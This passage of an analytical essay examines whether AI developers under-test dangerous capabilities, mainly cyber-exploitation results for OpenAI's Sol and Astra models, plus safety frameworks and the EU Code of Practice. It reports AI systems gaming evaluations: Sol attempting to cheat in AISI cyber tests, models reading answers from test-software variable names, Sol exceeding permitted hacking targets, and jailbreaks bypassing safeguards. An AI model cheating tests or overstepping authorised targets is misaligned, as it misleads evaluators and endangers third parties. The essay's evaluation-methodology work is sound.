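That set-up was VulnLMP, OpenAI's internal test of whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software, including browsers. OpenAI gave the model source code and a scaffold that could pursue many leads in parallel for long periods. Sol researched for several days, found credible flaws and gained partial control over some of the programs, but never produced a complete working attack. OpenAI thought the main obstacle was judgement about which leads deserved more work, not the breadth of the search.

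VulnLMP was probably a stronger set-up than ultra with its default four agents, since it ran for days and used a scaffold made for this kind of research. This weakens the simplest version of the complaint, that OpenAI advertised a team of agents but tested only a single agent for danger. But OpenAI did not say how many agents VulnLMP used or how many tokens they could use, so outsiders cannot confirm that it was stronger. If poor judgement was the main obstacle, adding more agents might not have helped much.

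Outside testers also found limits. The security company Irregular had Sol attack current software and hardware in its FrontierCyber test. Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges, including some that involved previously unknown flaws in widely used systems, but none of the nine in the hardest group. AISI found that Sol completed a simulated attack on a company network in seven of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten. It concluded that Sol could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had a way in. Neither result comes close to proving Critical capability, although AISI's shows a large improvement over GPT-5.5.

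OpenAI did not run the Critical test on the two smaller models, Terra and Luna. It argued that they would fail it too, because Sol had failed and they did worse than Sol on simpler tests such as the capture-the-flag puzzles. This is reasonable given how far they trailed Sol on ExploitGym, but it is not certain, since a smaller version of GPT-5 had once beaten the full model on simulated network attacks.

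### Strong tests of GPT-5.5 and Astra

OpenAI had already used VulnLMP in April to place GPT-5.5 below Critical, with much the same result. The model sustained research for several days and found promising flaws but did not complete an attack on the real software. OpenAI was also generous with attempts elsewhere in that card. It counted each of 15 simulated network attacks as passed if GPT-5.5 succeeded in any of 16 trials, and the model passed 14.

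Even these generous tests did not find the limit of GPT-5.5's ability. AISI gave it up to 50 million tokens per attempt on small tasks and 100 million on simulated networks, and its performance was still improving when it reached those caps. On the hardest small tasks, its success rate was 66.7% with one attempt and 90.5% with five.

In September, OpenAI described its strongest cyber set-up for GPT-6 Astra in the safety document. Its security experts ran Astra at ultra with web access and up to 64 subagents, 16 times ultra's default number of agents in the GPT-5.6 launch. They gave it a goal, source code and standard research tools. They could supervise it for safety and check its results, but could not suggest ideas or steer its research.

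OpenAI reported that Astra found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then realised that this build lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the attack, and it succeeded against the public version after another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra found and exploited a flaw in a hardened operating-system kernel within 12 hours.

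A tester who stopped Astra after six hours, the longer of the two ExploitGym limits used for Sol, or even after a full day, would have missed the browser attack. The OpenAI launch post mentions the expert tests but not the number of agents or the length of the runs. Here the elicitation asymmetry favours safety testing, since the most demanding and best-described set-up is in the system card.

However, OpenAI retired VulnLMP, the test it had used for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and tested Astra with the expert tests and a collection of automated ones instead.

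The change makes it harder to tell how much of the move from High to Critical came from the model rather than the set-up. OpenAI did not report running Sol with 64 subagents against the same browser and kernel. VulnLMP may even have given Sol an advantage, because OpenAI says the research campaigns in VulnLMP were "supervised and redirected over time", while Astra had to choose its own direction.

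Tests that included both models suggest that Astra itself was much better than Sol. On Sandbox Bench, a new internal test based mostly on unknown flaws, Astra broke into 10 of 22 targets and Sol broke into one. On Irregular's FrontierCyber, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. The new expert set-up alone therefore probably doesn't explain the Critical rating.

Irregular's results also give some reason to question the rating. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's own experts saw Astra succeed against two hardened targets, a browser and a kernel, but these were different targets, and OpenAI let Astra use the web while Irregular tested it without public internet access. OpenAI's threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, so rating Astra Critical after two successes was probably cautious.

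### When an old model's score changes

In September, OpenAI published new scores for GPT-5.6 Sol on benchmarks that it had advertised two months earlier.

| Benchmark | July score | September score | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 73.5% | 78.5% | Full credit for a completed attack |
| SEC-Bench Pro | 71.2% | 79.1% | A second agent checks the cause of each failure |
| ExploitGym | 33.7% | 30.3% | Time limit removed, internet access blocked |

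The model probably had not changed. OpenAI had updated Sol for ordinary chats in August, but according to OpenAI's card for that update, its coding tool Codex and its Work product kept the July version. The September scores are for the version in those two products and the programming interface.

On ExploitBench, the main change was how OpenAI counted success. If a model managed to run its own code but showed only 12 of the 16 stages along the way, it would score 75% for that flaw under the July rule and 100% under the September rule. The new rule is closer to the one used for the public leaderboard. It is also sensible, because an attacker who has taken control doesn't need to demonstrate the skipped stages. OpenAI also updated the software that ran the test, so the rule change may not account for the whole five-point rise.

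OpenAI found that the public grader for SEC-Bench Pro was not accurate enough at tracing failures to the right part of the source code, which limited how high any model could score. OpenAI added an agent to investigate the cause of failures, which raised scores. A stronger grader can also lower scores by catching invalid answers.

The ExploitGym score fell even though OpenAI removed the six-hour limit. OpenAI said the models were fast enough that the limit had little effect. It kept a cap on tokens and moved to a new version of the benchmark, which cuts off the internet and stops the model from installing extra software. These restrictions make it harder to cheat or escape the test environment, but they may also remove tools a real attacker would have. Some of Sol's July successes may have depended on such tools or on cheating, which AISI saw Sol attempt in 12% of AISI's cyber tests. OpenAI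 did not publish a breakdown, so outsiders cannot tell how much each change affected the score.

OpenAI's July post and July card agree, but the card's results differ from those in the September launch post on all three benchmarks. Because the July documents agree, it would be wrong to infer from these differences that OpenAI tested Sol with weak settings for safety on two benchmarks and for advertising on the third. A fair test for elicitation asymmetry has to compare documents from the same release, or at least results from the same version of the benchmark.

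The revisions did not consistently help OpenAI sell Astra either. Lowering Sol's ExploitGym score increased Astra's lead from 8.7 points to 12.1. But raising Sol's scores on the other two benchmarks reduced Astra's lead from 26.5 points to 21.5 on ExploitBench and from 14.2 to 6.3 on SEC-Bench Pro.

Some of OpenAI's other comparisons do flatter the newer model. In the July launch post, OpenAI wrote that Sol almost doubled GPT-5.5's ExploitGym score under the two-hour limit, from 15.1% to 24.9%, but that is an increase of only about 65%. A table further down the post puts the same 15.1% beside Sol's six-hour score of 33.7%, which makes Sol look more than twice as good. This comparison is unfair to GPT-5.5 unless it would have gained nothing from four more hours.

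GPT-5.5 had also scored much higher in figures published in June. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reported 25.95% on ExploitGym and 63.1% on SEC-Bench Pro for GPT-5.5, compared with 15.1% and 45.8% in the July post. Measured against the June score, Sol's gain on SEC-Bench Pro is 8.1 points instead of 25.4. The July post does not explain the lower scores. A longer time limit could account for the difference on ExploitGym, and OpenAI may have changed the benchmark version, grader or safeguards between announcements.

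In the same June figures, GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI built for security work, scored 39.5% on ExploitGym. That was 13.6 points more than the general model, and also more than the score advertised for Sol a month later. Part of the gain may come from fewer refusals. Either way, testing only the general model for dangerous capabilities could miss a good deal of what a developer, or a thief with the model's weights, could get it to do with further training.

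OpenAI acknowledged a similar problem in a footnote to Astra's launch post. It had made a new version of ExploitBench from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August, after Astra's training data ended. In the table, Astra scores 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. The footnote attributes Sol's low score to the benchmark's limit of 300 turns, which customers using maximum effort would not face. With fewer limits, Sol scored 11.5%, which makes Astra's score about three and a half times Sol's instead of about seven times.

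Readers who skip the footnote will overestimate how much better Astra is and underestimate the danger from Sol, which remained on sale. OpenAI could have avoided this by printing 11.5% in the table and keeping the 300-turn result in the footnote.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic faced the suspicion of hype more directly. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release, citing a leap in hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. A sceptic would say that calling the model too dangerous for general release also advertised it.

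Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

This distinction matters because attackers and defenders need somewhat different things. A defender mainly needs to find and fix flaws, and a working attack helps show which ones are urgent. An attacker can often start from a published flaw, and needs to exploit it before the owner installs the fix. Epoch AI's review therefore supports Anthropic's warning about misuse better than it supports the idea that Mythos transformed the search for flaws.

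Results from outside Anthropic also point to a real jump. AISI found that Mythos Preview solved its six longest cyber tasks on every attempt, even with a small token budget. In its July launch post, OpenAI reported an ExploitBench score of 74.2% for Mythos Preview, against 47.9% for its own GPT-5.5, which came out in the same month. OpenAI had no reason to inflate a rival's score, and it says in a footnote that every model used the same scaffold and five attempts.

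The lead did not last long, as Sol scored 73.5% about three months after Mythos Preview appeared. By then, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. The release dates alone don't show whether the original danger was exaggerated. A critic could read the quick release that way, but Anthropic had added safeguards and may have wanted the delay so that defenders could fix flaws before similar models became common.

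### Exaggerating to sell and understating to ship

Critics accuse developers of exaggerating dangers to attract customers and of understating them to avoid delays. A developer could do both in one launch by choosing tests and comparisons that make the model look very good at hacking, then using a weak test to keep it below the threshold that would restrict sales.

In its message about GPT-5.6, OpenAI called Sol its strongest cybersecurity model yet, but argued that it was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks on hardened targets. That message would suit a company that wanted its product to sound both useful to defenders and safe enough for wide release. It may also be true, since in VulnLMP Sol found many promising leads but could not turn them into a finished attack.

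The case for exaggeration is stronger for the advertised benchmarks than for the threshold decisions. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench but only 39.0% on the newer flaws. The second test gives no partial credit and may include flaws that nobody could fully exploit, so inflation may not explain the whole gap. But OpenAI suspects that Astra's exposure to old flaws in training inflated the first score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different published one from memory. OpenAI disclosed this in the system card, and warned in the launch post that exposure to old flaws may have affected benchmark results.

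The Critical rating is harder to dismiss as marketing because it came with commercial drawbacks for OpenAI. eSecurity Planet, citing the news site Axios, reported that OpenAI delayed Astra after it reached Critical during safety testing. The released model refused advanced security work that some cyber customers want, such as writing demonstration attacks. OpenAI also warned that the extra safety checks could slow or stop legitimate tasks, and it turned access off by default for large organisations. Publicity might make up for some of these drawbacks, but a company that only wanted attention could have advertised the benchmark scores without accepting the rating.

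The evidence that OpenAI understated GPT-5.6's cyber ability is weaker. OpenAI tested the model with reduced safeguards. This mattered because AISI kept finding jailbreaks, often within hours, that worked across many cyber tasks and seemed to leave the model's hacking skill intact. OpenAI also used long parallel runs on real software, published the partial successes, and had outside organisations run their own tests. Two months later it gave its next model the higher rating. The main weakness is that OpenAI didn't report the budget for VulnLMP.

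A developer can also use the danger of an old model to advertise a new one. In Astra's launch post, OpenAI reported a new test of whether a model stays within its permitted targets when a hacking task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, Sol, the older model, went beyond the permitted targets 48% of the time, and Astra never did. This is useful safety information, but customers learned about Sol's result when OpenAI had a replacement to sell that did better on the test.

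The questionable choices here mostly affect comparisons between a new model and its predecessor. OpenAI compared results obtained under different time limits, kept a score in its table that a turn limit had lowered, and used lower baseline scores for GPT-5.5 without explaining why. Each choice makes progress look faster than it was. Policymakers and security teams who use these scores to judge how quickly to prepare would do better to rely on tests that ran both models under the same adequate limits, such as Irregular's, where the result was 86 challenges against 34.

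## What comparisons across developers have found

Critics usually pick out a launch because something about it looks wrong, so a list of such cases can't show how common elicitation asymmetries are. Reviews that assess several developers on the same questions are better evidence, but almost all of them judge danger tests without comparing the test settings with those used for advertised scores.

### Stein-Perlman's verdict

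In June 2025, Stein-Perlman reviewed the danger-test reports of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI for AI Lab Watch. He concluded that the models' true capabilities were substantially, and sometimes massively, stronger than reported. He supported this with a few examples, including Anthropic's low RE-Bench result, and admitted that he had cherry-picked them because public information did not allow a systematic analysis. He did not score the companies or examine the settings behind their launch benchmarks.

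Given that admission, the examples show that poor elicitation happened, but not how often. Stein-Perlman also found that the settings he could see were sometimes good and sometimes bad, so his overall judgement depends partly on a guess about the ones he could not see. It is therefore unclear how far the published scores fall short in general.

Stein-Perlman mainly criticized the interpretation of test results. OpenAI's o3 model matched or beat the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. OpenAI said its models were on the cusp of the High threshold but did not explain which result would put them over it. Better elicitation would not have fixed that, because the scores were already high.

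One reader replied that demanding thresholds made sense because the tests were short and self-contained. Real projects require a model to keep track of far more information, so a good test score may overstate its practical ability. On this view, the overstatement from easy tasks counteracts the understatement from weak elicitation, but nobody has shown that the two errors are the same size. The argument is also weaker for cybersecurity in 2026, when OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on real software in runs lasting more than a day.

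### Settings in the published safety tests

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published a table of the elicitation methods that seven developers had reported for their dangerous capability tests. The table shows how much the number of attempts can vary within one company's safety testing, but it does not include scores or launch settings.

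OpenAI's entry, drawn from the o3 and o4-mini system card, lists 12 attempts for hacking puzzles, often a single attempt for self-improvement tasks, and a consensus of 32 answers for multiple-choice questions on biological risk. Anthropic's entry lists 30 attempts for hacking puzzles and five for long virology tasks. Both companies tested a helpful-only model, and neither reported fine-tuning a model on the dangerous tasks. Google DeepMind and Meta had mentioned no such methods, and DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI had reported no dangerous capability tests.

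OpenAI's three scoring rules can give very different results for the same level of ability. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly on each independent attempt. It scores 30% with one attempt and 98.6% if only one of 12 attempts has to be correct. Under consensus scoring, which uses the most common of 32 answers, it will score close to 100% if its wrong answers are scattered over many options, but about 1% if they are all the same.

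In 2025, OpenAI allowed its models many attempts in cybersecurity tests but few in self-improvement tests. Its settings for dangerous capability tests were therefore weak in some areas but not others, and an average over all the tests would hide the difference.

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies using evidence available by June 3. One of the 37 indicators covers how openly a company describes its elicitation strategy for danger tests, so a company could do well on it by fully describing a weak set-up. The experts combined this indicator with five others, such as outside testing and bug bounties, into one grade for risk assessment. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) failed.

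The evidence that the Institute gave the experts is more useful here than the grades. It includes these settings:

| Developer and model | Biology and chemistry tests | Cybersecurity tests |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Tools, scaffolds, extended thinking and helpful-only versions | Extended thinking off, default effort; one attempt on CyberGym, ten on Cybench |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Scaffold with a computer and browser for some tasks | 12 attempts on hacking puzzles, one on CVE-Bench; a version that refuses less |
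| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Deep Think mode | Scaffold with command line and web search; with and without Deep Think |
| Meta, Muse Spark | No external tools in sensitive tests; a helpful-only version | Scaffold with command line and Python |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Text-only questions in some tests | No settings listed |

The most surprising entry is Anthropic's cybersecurity testing of Opus 4.7, which it ran without extended thinking and at default effort, although it used extended thinking in biology. In its later card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic gave maximum effort as its standard for ordinary benchmarks. Anthropic seems to have done less to draw out Opus 4.7's abilities in the cybersecurity tests than on benchmarks, but showing this would require the launch benchmark settings for Opus 4.7 itself, on the same or similar tasks.

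The settings may not have mattered much on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, where Opus 4.7 already succeeded on 96% of single attempts. They could have mattered more on CyberGym, which has 1,507 tasks based on real software flaws. Anthropic had also experimented during training with ways to reduce the model's hacking ability, so a modest score might reflect a real loss of skill.

A more expensive mode can score lower. In Google's cybersecurity tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro did significantly worse in Deep Think mode than without it. If Google had tested only Deep Think mode, it would have underestimated the model.

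Meta described its biology results from tests without external tools as a lower bound. The possible underestimate made little difference to its conclusion, because Meta decided that Muse Spark without safeguards met its high-risk threshold anyway.

The Institute praised Anthropic for "strong elicitation" in its tests of AI research and misalignment. But Anthropic decided whether Opus 4.7 had crossed the threshold using the judgement of the executive in charge of its safety policy and a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's scale that combines many benchmarks. It did not use its task-based tests of AI research for this decision, and more attempts at those tasks would not have directly changed the executive's judgement or the index. Elicitation still affects the index, because the index is calculated from benchmark scores.

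Companies can also disagree about whether a test measures danger. Z.ai reported that its GLM-5 model scored 43.2% on CyberGym, but presented this as an ordinary capability result and gave no details of any danger tests. Anthropic used the same benchmark to assess risk. A review limited to tests labelled as safety tests would count CyberGym for Anthropic but miss it for Z.ai.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor disclosure from poor practice, since companies control what they publish. It also had to assume that their official reports were truthful. It says Stein-Perlman last updated his two websites in September 2025, so the Institute's index is one of the few cross-company reviews to cover models from 2026.

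### What companies promise in writing

Researchers have also compared developers' safety frameworks, the policies that set out how they will test for and manage severe risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 of these policies on 65 weighted criteria. One criterion is whether a company has justified its elicitation methods as comprehensive enough to match the efforts of people who might misuse the model. Two others are how it accounts for later improvements, such as fine-tuning and better scaffolds, and whether outsiders can repeat its tests.

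| Developer | Justification of elicitation | Later improvements | Repetition by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | 25% | 25% |
| Anthropic | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 50% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| Meta | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| G42 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Nvidia | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Cohere, Magic and Naver | 0% | 0% | 0% |

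OpenAI scored highest on elicitation because its framework explains several strategies in detail. Anthropic and Microsoft acknowledged that tests should reflect what realistic attackers could do and named some methods, but gave no quantities. Five companies scored zero, but the median elicitation score is 37.5%, about twice the median of 18% for the frameworks as a whole. Elicitation is therefore one of the better-developed parts of these policies.

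The scores rate what companies promise to do, which may differ from what they do. OpenAI's 90% is compatible with its decision to test GPT-6 Astra on machine-learning competitions without the high-compute harness it already had. A company with a thin policy might also test well. The policies also change, and Anthropic replaced its framework during the study.

The criterion is relevant to under-elicitation because Stelling and colleagues compared the companies' promises with the efforts of possible attackers. They did not ask whether the companies promise to test for danger as hard as they test for a launch, so a company could earn full marks and still use a stronger set-up for the results it advertises.

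The gap between the first two columns may become more important with time. OpenAI scores 90% for the methods it uses now but only 25% for how it allows for later improvements. Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies do not monitor outside changes such as the falling cost of elicitation. A developer may be right to assume at launch that few attackers would pay $1,000 to run a test's set-up, but that assumption may be wrong a year later if the price has fallen to $50.

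### The question of motive

One way to check whether commercial motives explain weak settings in danger tests is to look at testers who have no model to sell.

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited academic papers that test language models. They found 112,303 candidates dated from January 2022 to April 2026 in a database, and used a language model to identify the 18,574 that met their criteria, which cover medicine, law, coding, education, scientific reasoning and other subjects. They then used the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare the most capable model each paper tested with the best one publicly available at the time.

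Among the 12,668 papers for which a gap could be calculated, the median paper was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about four points a year.

The size of the gap depends heavily on when the researchers ran their tests, which most papers do not say. For papers with no date, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. Assuming no delay raises the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a one-year delay lowers it to 3.83. In the 746 papers with a stated and usable date, the median was 3.52. Academics do tend to test models that are behind the best available, but the headline figure may overstate the gap.

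The papers also give little detail about test settings. Of those with readable full text that tested a model capable of reasoning, 21.2% stated whether reasoning was on. Of the papers on models that can use tools, 5.6% stated whether the model had access to tools. Of 3,052 papers, 36 (1.2%) gave every setting that applied. Yet about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general rather than the model tested.

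The audit shows that researchers with no product to sell often test weaker systems than they could and describe their methods poorly, so weak or undisclosed settings are not enough to show commercial bias. The results don't quite show that academics under-elicit the models they choose. A paper that never mentions reasoning may still have used it, and testing an old model is a different fault from testing a new one badly.

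Gringras and Salahshoor tested whether academics who wanted to show that AI fails had chosen weak models. If they had, papers with negative conclusions would be further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones. After adjusting for subject, year and journal, the negative papers were 0.29 points closer to the frontier, a difference well within the margin of error. The interval ran from 0.79 points closer to 0.20 points further behind, so any such bias is probably small, although mistakes in classifying the conclusions could hide some of it.

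Gringras and Salahshoor do not know why the researchers chose those models, but they mention cost, limited access and publication delays as possible reasons. These reasons are much less convincing from a developer, which owns the model, has its own computers and can test before release.

Developers may have other innocent explanations. A safety team may be short of time, or it may keep an old set-up to compare new results with earlier ones, as AISI does when measuring time horizons. Separate teams may also use different software without intending to lower the danger score.

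A weak set-up is evidence of bias only to the extent that a biased developer is more likely to use one than an unbiased one. Suppose an unbiased developer would use weak settings in 60% of its danger tests because of cost and deadlines, and a biased one in 90%. Finding weak settings then multiplies the odds of bias by only 1.5. Suppose also that an unbiased developer would use a strong set-up for a launch benchmark but drop it for a nearly identical danger test 15% of the time, and a biased one 60% of the time. Finding that combination multiplies the odds by four. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why comparing a developer's settings on two similar tests gives better evidence of motive than a weak danger test alone.

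If commercial bias affects test settings, they should be weakest where a higher score would hurt the developer's business most. OpenAI's tests of its Pro models fit this to some extent, since it mostly reported them in areas where it had already applied the High safeguards. Its cybersecurity tests are evidence against it, because OpenAI used long parallel runs to look for the Critical level, where a positive result would restrict sales. With so few cases, either pattern could be due to chance.

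### What a systematic study would need

A systematic study would have to choose its cases before looking at the results. Researchers could take every major release by a set group of developers over two years and list each pair of a launch benchmark and a danger test with the same or nearly the same tasks. To avoid repeating the problem with Stein-Perlman's examples, they would need to keep the pairs with identical settings, such as GPT-5.6's hacking puzzles, as well as those with suspicious differences.

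For each pair of descriptions, researchers would record the model version and every setting. Two people could classify the differences independently, without knowing which description came from the launch post. They should count missing information separately, because an unreported setting was not necessarily weak.

The study would also need enough pairs. If the direction of each difference were random, at least eight of ten pairs would favour the launch score about 5% of the time, and at least nine would about 1% of the time. Even nine could mislead if they all came from one company or release, since a single decision about test software might explain them all.

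Published documents would be enough to show that settings differ, but not how the differences affected the scores. To measure that, researchers would have to run each launch benchmark with the full danger-test settings and each danger test with the full launch settings. Adding up estimates for individual settings instead would be risky, because in practice their effects overlap. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how small losses multiply with an example in which nine settings each preserve 95% of a model's performance and together leave only 63%, but this assumes that the effects are independent.

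The researchers would then need to find out whether the new danger score would have changed the developer's decision. If the developer relies on expert judgement rather than a fixed threshold, the researchers could show the same experts both sets of results, without saying which settings produced them, and ask them to rate each set.

Outsiders can make some of these comparisons with released models, but they usually can't run the helpful-only versions or see results that a company left out. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that external evaluators often get limited access, information and time. They propose three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can only send prompts to the model and get minimal information about it. At the highest, they can examine its internal workings and get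 comprehensive information. Rerunning a published benchmark might be possible at the lowest level, but reconstructing a company's own danger test would take considerably more access.

Motive would be the hardest part to establish, because it depends on what the company knew. Test logs could show whether staff tried a stronger set-up and then left out the result, and internal messages might show why. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that third parties check developers' safety claims using secure access to non-public information. Such an audit could compare the settings used for launch benchmarks with those used for dangerous capability tests.

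No study of this kind appears to have been published by December 2026. McFadyen and colleagues counted missing token limits in both launch posts and system cards, but they did not pair the scores for each model. Until someone does, it will remain unknown how often elicitation asymmetries occur, or even which direction they usually run.

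## Rules on how hard safety tests must try

Some rules set a minimum level of elicitation for dangerous capability tests, regardless of the settings the developer used for its launch scores. Testers must usually get at least as much from the model as a realistic attacker or user could. A developer can therefore use a weaker set-up than the one it advertised, if those attackers or users couldn't match the advertised one.

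### METR's 2024 guidelines

METR published early guidelines in 2024, mainly for tests of whether a model could act on its own. No tester can try every prompt, tool and training method that might raise a score. METR wanted testers to estimate what a moderate amount of this work would achieve, without having to do all of it.

Testers begin by training the model to follow instructions and use tools, and they give it the best scaffold they have. If they have several versions of the model or scaffold, they use the one that scores highest. They practise on one set of tasks and keep another for the final score. They then read the failed runs and sort the failures into three groups:

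- Spurious failures have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. Refusals and software crashes belong here, as does a wrongly set token or time limit that stops a run early.
- Real failures have no obvious fix. The model may reason badly about a difficult technical concept, for example, or lose track of its goal.
- Trade-offs have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens on a long task, but it may make more mistakes elsewhere if the tester tells it to check less.

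Spurious failures must not lower the final score. The tester has to fix the problem and rerun the task, repair the run and let it continue, or count the run as a success. The tester can handle trade-offs the same way, or try to fix them on the practice tasks and accept the failures that remain. Real failures count against the model, but only after the tester has made an honest attempt to fix them on the practice tasks.

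Suppose a model succeeds in 40 of 100 runs, and of its 60 failures, 25 are spurious, 10 are trade-offs and 25 are real. It scores 40% before any correction, 65% if the tester counts the spurious failures as successes, and 75% if the tester counts the trade-offs as successes too. If the threshold were 60%, whether the model reached it would depend on how the tester classified the failures.

METR says an attentive person with no expertise in the subject should be able to spot and correct a spurious failure, and the same mistake should keep recurring in the same direction. Some failures are still hard to classify. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-6 Astra had to identify which of five designed proteins would bind to a target. It scored 0.0%, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. Refusals don't explain the result, because a helpful-only version of Astra also scored 0.0%.

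Exactly one of the five proteins worked each time, so a model that named one at random would have been right 20% of the time. Astra may have named none or several, or the decoys may have misled it. OpenAI deliberately didn't tell the model how many would work, since knowing this would make the task easier. One extra line in the prompt might have raised the score considerably, which suggests the failure was spurious. But METR classes a failure as real if the missing hint would help only with a particular task. OpenAI retired the test, partly because some earlier versions of the model had worked out the number from the name of a variable in the test software.

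METR also wanted outsiders to be able to check the sorting by reading the transcripts. It said testers should declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and ideally another team would then try to improve it. If the score dropped after testers removed or repeated some runs, METR would treat that as evidence of manipulation. It described its recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way.

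METR's more recent advice concerns the length of a run, which the 2024 guidelines barely cover. METR warns that agents may plan differently for longer runs, so a tester who wants to know what an attacker could do in a day should run a one-day test rather than rely on the first day of a longer one.

### What developers have promised

In version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025), OpenAI committed to tests meant to approximate everything that the attacker in its threat model (its account of who might cause harm and how) could extract from the AI model. The tests should use "the highest-capability tier of system settings", a version with "a negligible rate of safety-based refusals" and "the best presently-available scaffolds". OpenAI adjusts these measures to the access it expects attackers to have, for example by adding fine-tuning if it plans to release a model's weights.

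OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) to revise the framework. The card for Astra, published the next month, still used the 2025 definition of Critical for cybersecurity.

Read literally, the 2025 wording covers some of the gaps in OpenAI's testing. A Pro version is a higher tier of settings than the ordinary model, and the high-compute harness OpenAI had already built for MLE-Bench Revised is a better scaffold than none. But OpenAI wrote only that its tests are "intended" to approximate what an attacker could do, which doesn't guarantee that they will. The framework also requires a new assessment of an existing model only when a change in how OpenAI deploys it makes the old report no longer reasonably applicable. If the ordinary model is a good proxy for Pro, as OpenAI claims, this rule doesn't require a new assessment for Pro.

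The exception doesn't apply to MLE-Bench Revised, which OpenAI uses to assess AI self-improvement. OpenAI defines the High level for this category only by how much a model helps the company's own researchers, with no outside attacker involved. The relevant user is therefore OpenAI, which has the harness and can afford to run it. A rule based on realistic use would call for the strongest set-up that OpenAI's researchers could use.

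Anthropic adopted a similar standard in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. To conclude that a model was below a threshold, Anthropic had to show that researchers with enough resources to represent realistic attackers could not get sufficiently useful results from it. Anthropic said it would assume that jailbreaks and weight theft were possible, and would therefore test versions of its models without safety training. It would also consider what attackers could gain from scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting.

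The assumption of theft matters in practice because a thief can fine-tune the model. OpenAI mentions fine-tuning only for weights it intends to release, so a company that followed OpenAI's wording could skip fine-tuning for a model it planned to keep on its own servers. Anthropic has revised its policy since 2024, so this comparison applies to the older text.

Google DeepMind made a looser commitment in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It said it seeks to give models suitable scaffolds and other additions so that its tests are more likely to reflect the systems people will build with those models. This wording covers ordinary products as well as attacks, but it doesn't specify an attacker or a level of effort, which may partly explain why Stelling and colleagues rated Google DeepMind below OpenAI and Anthropic on elicitation.

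### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's general-purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets more specific duties. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation when they test for severe risks. They must try to minimise both under-elicitation and the chance that a model deceives its testers. The Code lists ways to do this, including more computation, better scaffolds and tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering.

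Signatories must be able to elicit a model's capabilities at least as well as the misuse actors relevant to each risk. Their tests must also match the context in which they expect people to use the model, including its scaffolds and tools. That context includes planned products, and known uses of similar models unless the signatory can rule out the same use of its own. Signatories must give testing teams enough computation for long, parallel and repeated runs, and enough engineering help to find bugs and refusals that lower scores.

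The duty to match expected use matters for products whose selling point is extra computation. OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 Sol with the ultra setting, so tests with a single agent would not fully match how some customers use it, even if the attacker in the risk scenario could not afford ultra. OpenAI's expert cyber tests of Astra matched expected use more closely because they ran the model at ultra in the standard Codex software.

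A developer might still argue that an internal research harness is not part of any planned product. That argument would be weak for AI self-improvement, because the expected use includes the developer's own research, but the Code does not address that case directly.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that had signed the Code by August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show some other way of meeting the underlying duties in the EU's AI Act. Those duties took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

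How strict the requirement is depends on what the Commission accepts as state of the art. If the term means the best published method, a developer could comply while keeping a better private method for its launch benchmarks. If it includes the developer's own best methods, the developer would find it harder to defend an unexplained gap between the methods it uses for safety tests and for launch benchmarks.

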